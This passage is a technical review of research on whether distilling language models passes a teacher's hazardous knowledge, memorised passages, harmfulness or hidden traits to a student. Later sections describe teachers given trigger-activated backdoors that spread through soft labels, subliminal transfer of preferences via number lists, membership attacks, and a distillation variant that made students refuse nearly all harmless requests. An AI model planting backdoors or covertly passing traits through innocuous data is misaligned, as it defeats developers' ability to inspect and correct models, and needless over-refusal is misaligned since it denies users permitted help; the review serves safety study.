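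This damage may not show up in benchmark scores. In a larger experiment with a student of 3 billion parameters, keeping the top 12 tokens again made the student worse at predicting text than ordinary training did, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.37. Yet the student averaged 56.6 on benchmarks, compared with 55.6 after ordinary training and 57.5 with full soft labels. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that different cut-offs made little difference to general performance. A student can apparently get most of the general benefit from the likely tokens. The rare ones may matter more for isolated facts, but neither experiment tested facts that were missing from the student's text.

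Truncation is not a reliable safeguard, because another method takes equally little storage and preserves the rare tokens. Anshumann and colleagues drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and stored the counts, which covered about 12 different tokens per position. A token with a probability of 0.1% is rarely drawn, but over many positions it gets the right weight on average. A 300-million-parameter student trained this way matched the loss of one trained on full soft labels. The update to its weights pointed within 4 degrees of the update from full soft labels, compared with 58 degrees when only the top 12 tokens were kept and 30 degrees when the top 300 were kept.

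### Passages the student has trained on

If the hazardous documents stay in the training text, soft labels seem to make a student less likely to reproduce them word for word. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages using the teacher's soft labels, with forward KL and a temperature of 2. They also trained a baseline model of the student's size on the passages in the ordinary way.

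To test recall, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and had it continue with its most likely token at each step. A passage counted as memorised only if the next 50 tokens were all correct. They repeated the experiment with two other model families:

| Share of passages memorised | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
| Baseline | 0.17% | 0.40% | 0.86% |
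| Student | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

In every family, the student memorised less than half as much as the baseline and also performed better on new text. The OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 students closed more than 80% of the gap in loss between baseline and teacher, and the Pythia student closed about a sixth.

To isolate the teacher's influence, Borkar and colleagues looked at 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student reproduced 18 of them, or 0.9%. The teacher and the baseline had both memorised nearly all the other text that the student could reproduce.

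The teacher's contribution was larger in the other families. About 13% of what the OLMo-2 student memorised (roughly 120 passages) and 27% of what the Qwen-3 student memorised (roughly 700) came from the teacher alone. But the OLMo-2 teacher had memorised around 89,000 passages and the Qwen-3 teacher around 34,500, so at most a few per cent of their passages reached the students.

However, the 1,955 passages were the ones a model of the student's size had failed to memorise while training directly on the text, so any student that small would probably miss most of them, whatever the teacher supplied. All the students in these experiments were much smaller than their teachers. The 0.9% figure therefore reflects the student's size as well as the training signal.

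The student memorised less than the equally large baseline because the two were trained with different losses. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 100%, even where there is no good reason to expect that token. Forward KL pushes the student only towards the teacher's probabilities, and a student too small to match them can spread probability over more tokens. Borkar and colleagues examined 696 passages that the teacher and baseline had memorised and the student had not. Both the baseline's and the student's predictions were generally uncertain, but the baseline gave the true text a high probability and the student gave it a low one.

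They also trained a student on text that the teacher had written. The teacher received the first 50 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 206, always choosing the most likely token. This student memorised 0.07% of the original passages, the same share as the soft-label student, and about 70% of the passages it memorised were ones the soft-label student had also memorised. But it reproduced 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, while the soft-label student reproduced 18.

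A likely reason is that when a teacher continues a memorised passage, it writes out the rest of it. The student then trains on a word-for-word copy as it would on any ordinary text, with the full training signal towards each token, so withholding the teacher's probabilities gives no protection. Still, 50 passages is only 2.6% of the 1,955, so the choice of signal mattered less than the student's small size.

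### Why exact recall is a poor measure of knowledge

Getting 50 tokens right in a row is a demanding test. A model that picks the correct token 98% of the time will complete 36% of passages if its errors are independent. At 95% it will complete 8%, and at 90% only 0.5%. A student could lose nearly all of its exact recall while still getting 90% of tokens right, and somebody who wanted to misuse the model wouldn't need the original wording.

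Borkar and colleagues also tried a looser measure that counted near-matches, and the student again had about half as many as the baseline, 502 against 1,104. But a near-match is still close to a quotation, so this measure doesn't test whether the model can answer a question about the passage.

The passages that models memorise are also mostly text that a file-compression program can shrink a great deal, so they tend to be repetitive or predictable. They could be largely boilerplate, and the count would not include a student's knowledge of a rare technical detail.

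Soft labels had a smaller effect on tests of factual knowledge. In the experiments by He and colleagues described earlier, a pretrained student that trained on an equal mix of soft labels and ordinary text scored 53.9% on TriviaQA, compared with 56.7% after ordinary training alone. On two other sets of factual questions, the difference was less than one point. This student lost at most 5% of its factual recall, while Borkar and colleagues' students lost more than half of their exact recall. The comparison is rough, because their students trained on soft labels alone, whereas He and colleagues' student had learned most of its facts beforehand. Even so, a large drop in recitation need not mean a large drop in usable knowledge.

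A student can also carry traces of the specific records its teacher trained on. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, trained teachers on 5,500 instructions with answers and distilled them on a different 5,500. They tried to tell from the student alone whether a given record had been in the teacher's data. They scored each of these attacks by how often it ranked a random record from the teacher's data above a random outside one, so guessing gives 50%. With forward KL, the best attack on the largest GPT-2 student reached 76%, even though the student had never trained on the teacher's records. Leakage was lower with reverse KL and in smaller students.

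The leak was weak in absolute terms. Attacks tuned to wrongly flag 5% of outside records caught about 7% of the teacher's records in the GPT-2 students. A student can also show traces of a document without being able to state anything it contains. Zhang and colleagues could best detect the teacher's records on tasks such as creative writing, but students repeated the most text on classification and questions about a supplied passage.

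### Rare hazardous facts

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from whether the students had already seen what they were tested on. Behrens and Zdeborová tested students on pairs missing from their training data. Information about those pairs could reach a student only through soft labels, and a student trained on bare labels learned nothing about them. Borkar and colleagues tested students on passages from the students' training data. In that case, training on the bare token pushes a student as strongly as possible towards reciting the text, and a soft label weakens that push.

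The same difference explains why temperature had opposite effects. Raising it shifts weight from the most likely token to the others. This makes it easier for the student to reconstruct facts it never saw, and harder to recite a passage in which every token must rank first. Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced exact recall. They contrast this with *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), in which Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues found that students distilled at lower temperatures revealed less about which records were in the training data. The two findings are compatible if recitation depends on the top token and subtler traces of the training data depend on the others.

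The studies also differed in content and student size. A random pair is a single short fact, while 50 tokens of web text are a long string. Behrens and Zdeborová mostly gave teacher and student the same architecture, while Borkar and colleagues' students had between an eighth and a quarter of their teachers' parameters. Forward KL can transfer a lot of knowledge when the student is as large as the teacher and the text includes direct questions about the facts. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) found that two such students answered 54% and 93% of questions about random facts that were new to them.

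The experiments with unseen pairs more closely resemble the situation of a developer who has removed the hazardous documents. Even after this filtering, the teacher's soft labels for a passage from an ordinary chemistry textbook could contain a hint, if the teacher gives a small probability to a continuation it learned from a hazardous document. Whether such hints add up to a usable fact depends on how much of the remaining text is related to the subject, and on whether the developer keeps the small probabilities and uses a high temperature. The leak is probably much smaller than in the experiments, because ordinary text would rarely be as close to a hazardous fact as one random pair was to another.

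How firmly the teacher has memorised a fact also matters. When He and colleagues trained students from random weights, soft labels beat ordinary training on the facts the teacher was most confident about, and the advantage disappeared as its confidence fell. Firmly memorised facts are therefore a greater risk than weakly memorised ones, which will include many rare facts.

A developer who leaves the documents in and relies on soft labels to limit what the student learns from them has less reason for confidence. The student would probably recite fewer hazardous passages than a model trained on them without soft labels. But it would still have trained on all of them, using the teacher's probabilities, and a recitation test could miss most of what it had learned.

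## Soft labels computed on the student's own text

A student trained on existing text learns to continue passages that others wrote, but when people use it, it has to continue its own text. After an early mistake in a long answer, it is continuing a passage unlike those it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token.

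Developers often combine this method with reverse KL, and the combination seems to pass on skills much better than unfamiliar facts. The evidence comes from tests on random tables, codes, recent news, biomedical papers and new software functions, all harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge.

### How the teacher corrects the student

The developer gives the student a prompt, and the student writes an answer, sampling one token at a time. The developer then runs the teacher over the same prompt and answer. At each position, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, given everything the student has written so far, including any mistakes. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions. The updated student then writes the next batch of answers.

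Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by an AI company, gives an example in which the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from what the student had already written. The correction therefore fell mostly on the places where the reasoning went wrong.

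The post compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade every move of your own games. In reinforcement learning, the student typically learns only whether it won.

The detailed feedback saves a lot of computing. Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison by the Qwen developers, who started from a student already trained on teachers' text. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Fu, Huang and colleagues list other recent models whose developers report using on-policy distillation, including MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

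### Why reverse KL is slow to teach an unlikely answer

Reverse KL swaps the roles of the two models in the forward KL formula:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

As before, pᵢ is the student's probability for token i and qᵢ is the teacher's. The loss is now large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) and *MiniLLM* (2023) were early applications of on-policy training to language models. *MiniLLM* argues for reverse KL because a small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write. Forward KL makes the student try, so it gives probability to poor text that the teacher would almost never produce. With reverse KL, the student can concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers and ignore the rest.

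The drawback appears when the student considers the right answer very unlikely. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, derive how hard each loss pushes on the logit of token i. Leaving out a factor that both losses share, the pushes are:

forward KL: qᵢ − pᵢ

reverse KL: pᵢ × [log(qᵢ / pᵢ) + KL(p ‖ q)]

As an illustration, take a question with ten possible answers. The student is confidently wrong, and the teacher has the same probabilities with the right answer and the student's favourite swapped:

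| Answer | Student | Teacher | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 0.001 | 0.991 | +0.990 | +0.014 |
| The student's favourite | 0.991 | 0.001 | −0.990 | −0.068 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | +0.007 |

For the right answer, the bracket in the reverse KL formula is 13.7, because the two models' probabilities are far apart. But the formula multiplies this by the student's probability for that answer, 0.001, so the push is only 0.014. Reverse KL mainly lowers the probability the student gives its top answer, which is wrong. The right answer gains only twice as much as each of the eight other wrong answers.

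The push grows as the student becomes less sure. If each training step changed the ten logits by exactly these amounts, the right answer would become the student's first choice after 4 steps under forward KL and 19 under reverse KL. If the student had initially given it a one-in-a-million probability, forward KL would need about 8 steps and reverse KL several thousand. Strauss and colleagues proved that, in general, when training adjusts the logits directly, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the answer's initial improbability under forward KL and much faster under reverse KL.

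The calculation also assumes that the developer compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token. Thinking Machines Lab used a version that takes less compute because it needs only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. This student would write the right answer about once in a thousand attempts, so the teacher would rarely score it.

### Random tables as facts, branching sums as skill

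Tang and Yang designed an experiment to separate the facts a student gains from its skill in using them. Each "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits. To combine two four-digit numbers, a model had to look up four entries, one for each position. The entries followed no rule, so a model could answer only if it had memorised them.

The skill was combining seven such operations in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a tree, the model has to work out one branch, keep the result while working out another, and then combine the two results.

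Every student first learned 20 tables and how to work through chains. It did not learn five further tables, and it could solve almost no trees. The researchers then turned three copies of this student into teachers by teaching one the five missing tables, another how to solve trees using the old tables, and the third both. A fourth copy, left unchanged, served as a control teacher. They repeated this with four base models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, using reverse KL on the students' own text.

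Students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes had not appeared in training, averaged over the four models, while students of the control teacher solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered 13.1% of single questions about those tables, although the teacher answered all of them. On chains in which every step used a new table, they got 0.5% right. Allowing 32 attempts per question raised these scores to just 15.7% and 2.6%, so the failures weren't only due to students ranking a known answer too low. Students of the teacher with both advantages also learned to solve trees but not to recall the new tables reliably.

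The 13.1% probably understates how many table entries the students learned, because an answer counted only if all four digits were right. One student, for example, got no credit for writing 0135 where the answer was 8135. A student that knew 60% of the entries would score about 13% if its errors were independent. The score on chains is low for the same reason, since one wrong digit anywhere in the seven steps usually makes the final answer wrong.

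### Changing the loss

Tang and Yang then varied the loss and the writer of the training text separately for two of the models. This table gives the scores on single questions about the new tables:

| Loss | Text written by | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Student | 11% | 33% |
| Forward KL | Student | 54% | 94% |
| Forward KL | Teacher | 54% | 93% |

How well the student learned the facts depended heavily on the loss and hardly at all on who wrote the text. Writing its own text did help the student with trees, where it gave higher probabilities to correct solutions under both losses and solved more trees in three of four comparisons.

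They attribute this to reverse KL penalising mistakes mainly on tokens the student already produces. A student that gives the right answer a negligible probability therefore receives almost no penalty for leaving it out. The worked example is similar, but its total penalty is not small, since both losses equal 6.8. Only the push on the right answer is small, so the formulas from Strauss and colleagues describe the problem more exactly.

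The example also assumes a student that is confidently wrong, but Tang and Yang report that their students spread their probability over several candidates. If a student gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.1, reverse KL pushes the right one up by 0.62 and forward KL by 0.89. That gap seems too small to account for the difference between 54% and 11%, so the weak push is probably only part of the explanation.

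Some mixtures of the two losses worked well. ToDi, which weights forward and reverse KL separately for each token, gave the best results on both tests with Qwen3-4B, scoring 64% on the new tables and 86% on unseen trees. Two other mixtures left the student at 9% and 14% on the new tables. All of these methods are on-policy distillation, so knowing that a student was trained that way isn't enough to tell how many facts it learned.

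The experiments used one random seed and trained small add-on sets of weights rather than the whole model. The teacher and student always started from the same model, unlike when a large model is distilled into a small one.

### Recent news and competition mathematics

To check the result on natural language, Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after the training data of their student, Qwen3-4B, ended. They trained one teacher on the answers and another on competition mathematics, then distilled each into the student with reverse KL:

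| Model | Recent facts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Teacher trained on recent facts | 84.6% | 13.9% |
| Its student | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| Teacher trained on mathematics | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| Its student | 10.8% | 23.9% |

The first teacher's student made no net gain on the recent facts, even though it had practised on the test questions. This is stronger evidence than the results from the random tables, where students did learn something.

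The mathematics result is weaker. The student recovered about a quarter of the gap, but this was a gain of 13 problems on a test of only 201. The student of the other teacher gained 4 problems, even though that teacher was worse at mathematics than the student was before distillation. Some of the difference could be chance.

### Facts that still get through

Other teams have found that reverse KL slows the transfer of unfamiliar facts, but not that it prevents it. Strauss and colleagues tested a student model on 96 functions added to Python libraries after the model's release. They looked at cases where the student initially gave the start of the correct function name a probability of at most 0.001. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student soon named the right function as often as its teacher. With reverse KL alone, it improved much more slowly.

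In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) used the same model as teacher and student but showed a document only to the teacher. When the document was a list of random codes, students trained with reverse KL lagged behind those trained with forward KL, whether the student or the teacher had written the training text. In the easiest case shown, students learned the codes within 100 steps with forward KL but were still improving at step 400 with reverse KL. A longer run would presumably have taught them more of the codes, so the length of training matters as well as the loss.

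They found a separate problem with long facts. If the code is ABCD and the student begins with X, the teacher's remaining probabilities are for what should follow X, so the student can't practice continuing from A until it has learned to write A. Even with forward KL, students trained on their own text did badly on hard codes longer than a few dozen tokens, while students trained on the teacher's text learned them. A long hazardous procedure full of unfamiliar details might be hard to transfer for the same reason.

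Distillation transferred knowledge from real documents more easily than it transferred random codes. On questions about biomedical papers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1% before training and 73.3% when given the paper. On-policy distillation with reverse KL raised its score without the paper to 31.7%, closing about a third of the gap. Forward KL on text generated by the teacher raised it to 39.2%. The answer to a biomedical question is often a term the student has already learned, so before distillation the student was probably more likely to generate that answer than a random code. This makes the biomedical test closer to the case of a pretrained student trained on a lot of ordinary biology or chemistry.

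Tang and Yang cite a result that seems to contradict theirs. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, also used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher received articles about natural disasters in 2025 and a sample answer to each training question, while the student wrote its own responses without either. The student's score on questions about the disasters rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 80% for ordinary training on the answers. When the teacher received only the articles, the student reached 75%.

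It shouldn't matter much whether the teacher has a fact in its weights or in a document in its prompt, because the student gets only probabilities either way. The loss is a more likely reason for the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method using reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. Their result fits Tang and Yang's finding that students can learn facts from their own text when the loss is forward KL.

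### Refusals and willingness

Willingness to answer seems to pass easily through on-policy distillation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give harmful answers, then had them score students' own answers to harmless prompts. The students became more harmful, and more so than students trained only on the text of the teachers' answers. Students trained on soft labels for the teachers' answers became about as harmful as the on-policy students, so the teacher's probabilities seem to have mattered more than who wrote the text. However, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a student picked up more of a safe teacher's resistance to attacks when the student wrote the text than when the teacher did.

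This result is plausible if the training mostly strengthens what a student can already do. A typical chat model can already both refuse and comply, so a student could become more willing to share hazardous facts from its pretraining while learning few new ones from the teacher.

Refusals can also increase for reasons that have little to do with the teacher. In a less common variant of the method, the loss covers the whole answer instead of treating each token separately. Strauss and colleagues found that this variant made a student refuse nearly all harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions match easily on them, and the loss rewards that match.

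### What this means for hazardous knowledge

A student trained with reverse KL probably gains few hazardous facts that are entirely new to it. Tang and Yang's student models learned the missing facts poorly, even though the prompts asked about them directly. A student distilled on ordinary programming and mathematics prompts would rarely write about weapons, so the teacher would have even fewer chances to correct it.

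Reverse KL does less to stop the student from inheriting facts it already half knows. If pretraining left the student with a few plausible answers, reverse KL can push it firmly towards the one its teacher rates most likely. Developers also choose a loss for performance rather than for safety. Strauss and colleagues found that reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better on mathematics, especially when the teacher was much larger than the student. That gives developers a reason to keep using it for reasoning, though they could switch to a mixture such as ToDi if it proved better for that too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes its loss only as the KL divergence, and its smaller models had already trained on text from their teachers, which could pass on facts before the on-policy stage began.

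The larger risk may be that the student gets better at using the knowledge it already has. Tang and Yang's tree teacher had no facts that its students lacked, yet it taught them to combine facts in ways they previously could not. A teacher with no hazardous knowledge might similarly help a student assemble hazardous facts left over from pretraining into a workable plan. None of these experiments tested that directly.

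Thinking Machines Lab saw a small effect of this kind with real documents. It trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but made it worse at following instructions. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B, which had never seen the documents, as the teacher and the newly trained model as the student for on-policy distillation on general chat prompts. The student recovered most of its ability to follow instructions, and its score on the company questions rose to 41%. The teacher scored only 18% on those questions, so testing its knowledge would not have predicted the student's improvement.

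## Sampled answers without probabilities

To distill with sampled answers, a developer sends the teacher a list of prompts, saves its answers, usually discards the malformed or wrong ones, and trains the student on the rest as if people had written them.

A student trained on sampled answers never receives the teacher's probabilities, but those probabilities determine how often each token appears. Over many samples, the average loss is therefore the same as with soft labels, but individual samples are very noisy, so the student learns more slowly.

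The noise hardly matters for a fact the teacher states. If the student gives the right token a probability of 0.001 and the teacher writes that token, training pushes the token's logit up by 0.999, compared with 0.014 under reverse KL in the earlier example. The student learns the fact as it would from a textbook. This probably explains why Borkar and colleagues' student learned a few more of its teacher's memorised passages from the teacher's text than from soft labels.

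A fact the teacher never states can reach the student only if knowing it changes something else the teacher writes. Suppose the training that taught the teacher a fact also made it write a particular number 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. A soft label contains the 1.1% directly, but a student trained on sampled text would need about 40,000 numbers before the extra appearances stood out from chance. Even then, it would learn how often to write the number but not the fact, unless its own weights happened to link the two.

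The subject of the answers therefore affects how easily hazardous knowledge can be detected. If the teacher answers questions about weapons, the facts are in the text, where a filter or a human reader can look for them, but a reader can't see whatever gets through in answers about something else. Harmless chemistry answers, which improved Kaunismaa and colleagues' students at weapons tasks, fall in between. Researchers have studied the invisible transfer with harmless stand-ins such as benchmark questions, favourite animals and letter counting.

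### Benchmark questions that only the teacher trained on

The most direct test for knowledge comes from Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained each teacher on one of two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school science), until it answered with a single letter. Each teacher then wrote 3,000 continuations of random number sequences and 3,000 answers to general questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. None of this text contained a benchmark question or answer.

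Some students trained on the text alone. Others trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same text, cut down to the 1,000 most likely tokens. These are their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions, in per cent:

| Student | Teacher's score | Before | Numbers, text only | Numbers, soft labels | General answers, text only | General answers, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.6 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 |
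| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.6 | 26.3 | 29.8 | 29.3 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4B | 64.6 | 29.3 | 31.3 | 28.8 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.6 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 | 29.8 | 28.8 |

Every student that trained on text alone improved, even when the text was nothing but numbers. Soft labels gave no consistent advantage.

On ARC, training on text alone raised Qwen3-1.7B from 73.7% to 76.8% with numbers and 78.0% with general answers. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 50.0% to 56.3% and 57.3%, respectively. The Gemma students' scores moved by less than a point. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the Gemma models had little room to improve. That is true of Gemma-4B, which started at 89.4%, but not of Gemma-2B, which started at 77.8%, 11 points below its teacher.

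Fine-tuning on any text can shift a model's score, so the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3-0.6B with a clean teacher, the same Qwen3-1.7B without the benchmark training. Converted from percentages into questions answered correctly, the results were:

| Training material | GPQA, clean teacher | GPQA, benchmark teacher | ARC, clean teacher | ARC, benchmark teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
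| Numbers, text only | 56 | 59 | 556 | 660 |
| Numbers, soft labels | 56 | 58 | 609 | 650 |
| General answers, text only | 52 | 62 | 577 | 671 |
| General answers, soft labels | 51 | 59 | 574 | 664 |

Before distillation, the student answered 52 of the 198 GPQA questions and 586 of the 1,172 ARC questions correctly.

### How much of the gain was knowledge

The GPQA result for number sequences is very weak. The student answered seven more questions correctly than it had at the start, but the clean teacher's student gained four, so only three questions, or 1.52 points, can be credited to the benchmark training. The teacher answered 112 questions correctly, 60 more than the student had at the start. The student recovered 12% of that gap, or 5% after subtracting the four questions gained with the clean teacher.

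A difference of three questions could easily be luck. Guessing would get about 50 of the 198 questions right, and all these students scored close to that. If two such students disagreed on 50 questions, with one right and the other wrong each time, chance alone would typically put their scores about seven questions apart. The ten-question difference for general answers is more suggestive but not conclusive, and the researchers trained each student only once.

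The differences on ARC are much too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But the two benchmarks test different things. The GPQA teacher trained on a larger set that includes GPQA Diamond, so it could have passed on memorised answers to the test questions. The ARC teacher trained on 1,119 questions that aren't in the test, so its students can't have inherited memorised test answers, only something more general that helps with ARC questions.

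Whatever the students got from the benchmark teacher probably wasn't science. The benchmark training raised the teacher's ARC score by 81 questions, from 864 to 945, but in three of the four comparisons its student beat the clean teacher's student by more than that: 104, 94 and 90 questions. A student is unlikely to have learned more science from that training indirectly than the teacher did directly. The clean teacher also knew far more science than its students did at the start, yet three of the four got worse.

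A likelier explanation is that the student got better at the multiple-choice format. The researchers recorded whichever letter the model rated most likely, so a small model that favours one letter regardless of the question loses many points, and regains them if it stops favouring that letter. The teachers had trained only on choosing letters. Comparison with a teacher trained on the same questions with shuffled answers would show how much of the gain came from this, but the only control was a teacher with no multiple-choice training. The same doubt applies to the GPQA scores.

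Earlier work on the same problem found a much larger effect, using soft labels and training questions that resembled the test. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a tiny BERT model (an older type of language model) on GPQA until it scored 95%, then distilled it into another tiny BERT using 20,000 medical exam questions. The student scored 74% on GPQA, while a model trained on the medical questions without a teacher scored 26%, so the student closed 69% of the gap between that model and the teacher. A student still scored 57% when the medical answer options were replaced with random characters. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters reached only 39%, although its teacher scored 100%.

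This resembles Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with random pairs, in that every training question had the same form as the test questions and came with the teacher's preferences among the options. When the researchers gave the teacher's signal no weight, the score fell to 26%, about what guessing gives. Those students trained on the medical dataset's correct answers rather than the teacher's, so the result doesn't show that sampled answers would have failed.

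### Refusals that depend on a trigger

Mansurov and colleagues also gave some teachers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. These teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger and seldom refused others. The triggers were a rare word, two numbers, and a set of common words scattered through the prompt.

The backdoor did not pass through text. Students trained on text alone refused an average of 1.7% of triggered requests across all the triggers, slightly less than the 2.2% for undistilled models. Students trained on soft labels refused an average of 20.5%. The common-word trigger passed most easily when students trained on soft labels for general answers. Those students refused between 19% and 85.5% of requests with that trigger, compared with 0% to 3% for students trained on the text of the same answers.

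The teachers' text contained no examples of the backdoor, but the soft labels could still give a small probability to starting a refusal, perhaps a slightly larger one wherever one of the trigger's common words appeared. The students learned to refuse, but none of them repeated the exact sentence their teachers used, and some made up reasons, such as that the trigger was a typing error.

A hazardous fact is more like the backdoor than like a habit of choosing letters well. A teacher uses the fact when a question calls for it, but otherwise the fact may have almost no effect on what the teacher writes. If so, text about other subjects would transmit very little of it. Even the soft-label result may overstate the risk for facts, because every student already knew how to refuse and only had to learn when to do it.

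### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from unrelated text. In the best-known version, the researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They delete anything that isn't a number and train a copy of the original model on what remains. When asked for its favourite animal, this student often names the owl.

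The effect can be very strong. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on whether a student picks up its teacher's preference for cats. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of answers. A student of a teacher with no preference chose it in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher chose it in 91.1%.

It usually requires the student to start from the same weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, recount. A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let d be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. On a text x, this change shifts the model's outputs by roughly J(x)d, where J(x) is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that starts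 from the original weights and trains to match the teacher's outputs takes its first step in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The overlap between that step and d is

d · J(x)ᵀJ(x)d = |J(x)d|²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the first step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer if their outputs differ at all. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. A student with different starting weights has a different table J, and the guarantee disappears.

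The guarantee covers the direction of the step but not its size. If learning a fact hardly changed how the teacher continues a list of numbers, then J(x)d is close to zero and so is the step. With sampled text, the step is the same on average, but sampling noise can overwhelm it.

One of several proposed explanations for how a preference gets into the numbers is that a model's weights entangle unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives an example in which making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely, and putting "087" in a prompt can make the model favour owls. Number frequencies alone can pass on part of the preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment in which numbers for new lists were drawn at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in a teacher's lists. Students trained on the random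 lists still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the real ones.

Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because the preference still passes when researchers remove the entangled tokens. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love an animal acts like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar one. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, almost none of the preference reached the student. They also added the vectors for 16 animals directly to the original model. Four had no effect on its stated preference, and students did not pick up those four preferences either.

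The effect is fragile even between identical models. It appears mainly with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at a certain matrix size, which varied by animal, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. A preference for wolves reached 50% when the instructions were the same in training and testing, but at most 20% when they differed.

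A student may show no preference even if the text it trained on contains evidence of the teacher's preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama-3 students hardly changed, although the researchers could approximately recover the teacher's instruction from the training data.

Subliminal learning is therefore a doubtful explanation for Mansurov and colleagues' number-sequence results. They trained all of the students' weights, and the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues did the same. Qwen3-0.6B also can't have started from the weights of a teacher almost three times its size. The students that did start from the same model as their teachers gained slightly less on GPQA from the number sequences than the smaller students did, although they should have gained the most if shared weights were responsible.

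### New abilities and latent ones

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student can learn a new ability from unrelated text. They randomly generated a small neural network that turns four numbers into four others by no recognisable rule, and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers removed every text that contained a digit or a word related to the task, and started the student from the same model as the teacher.

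Each score is the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explained. The teacher scored 0.92, and a student trained on filtered soft labels scored 0.38. A linear formula fitted to the teacher's examples scored 0.27, so the student had learned something beyond the general trend. With two other random networks, however, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula.

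A student trained on the sampled text alone scored 0.00. It had learned to answer with four numbers separated by commas, which the original model did only 0.1% of the time, but the numbers were useless. This supports the suspicion about the benchmark scores, since the student here learned the format of the answers from sampled text but not their content.

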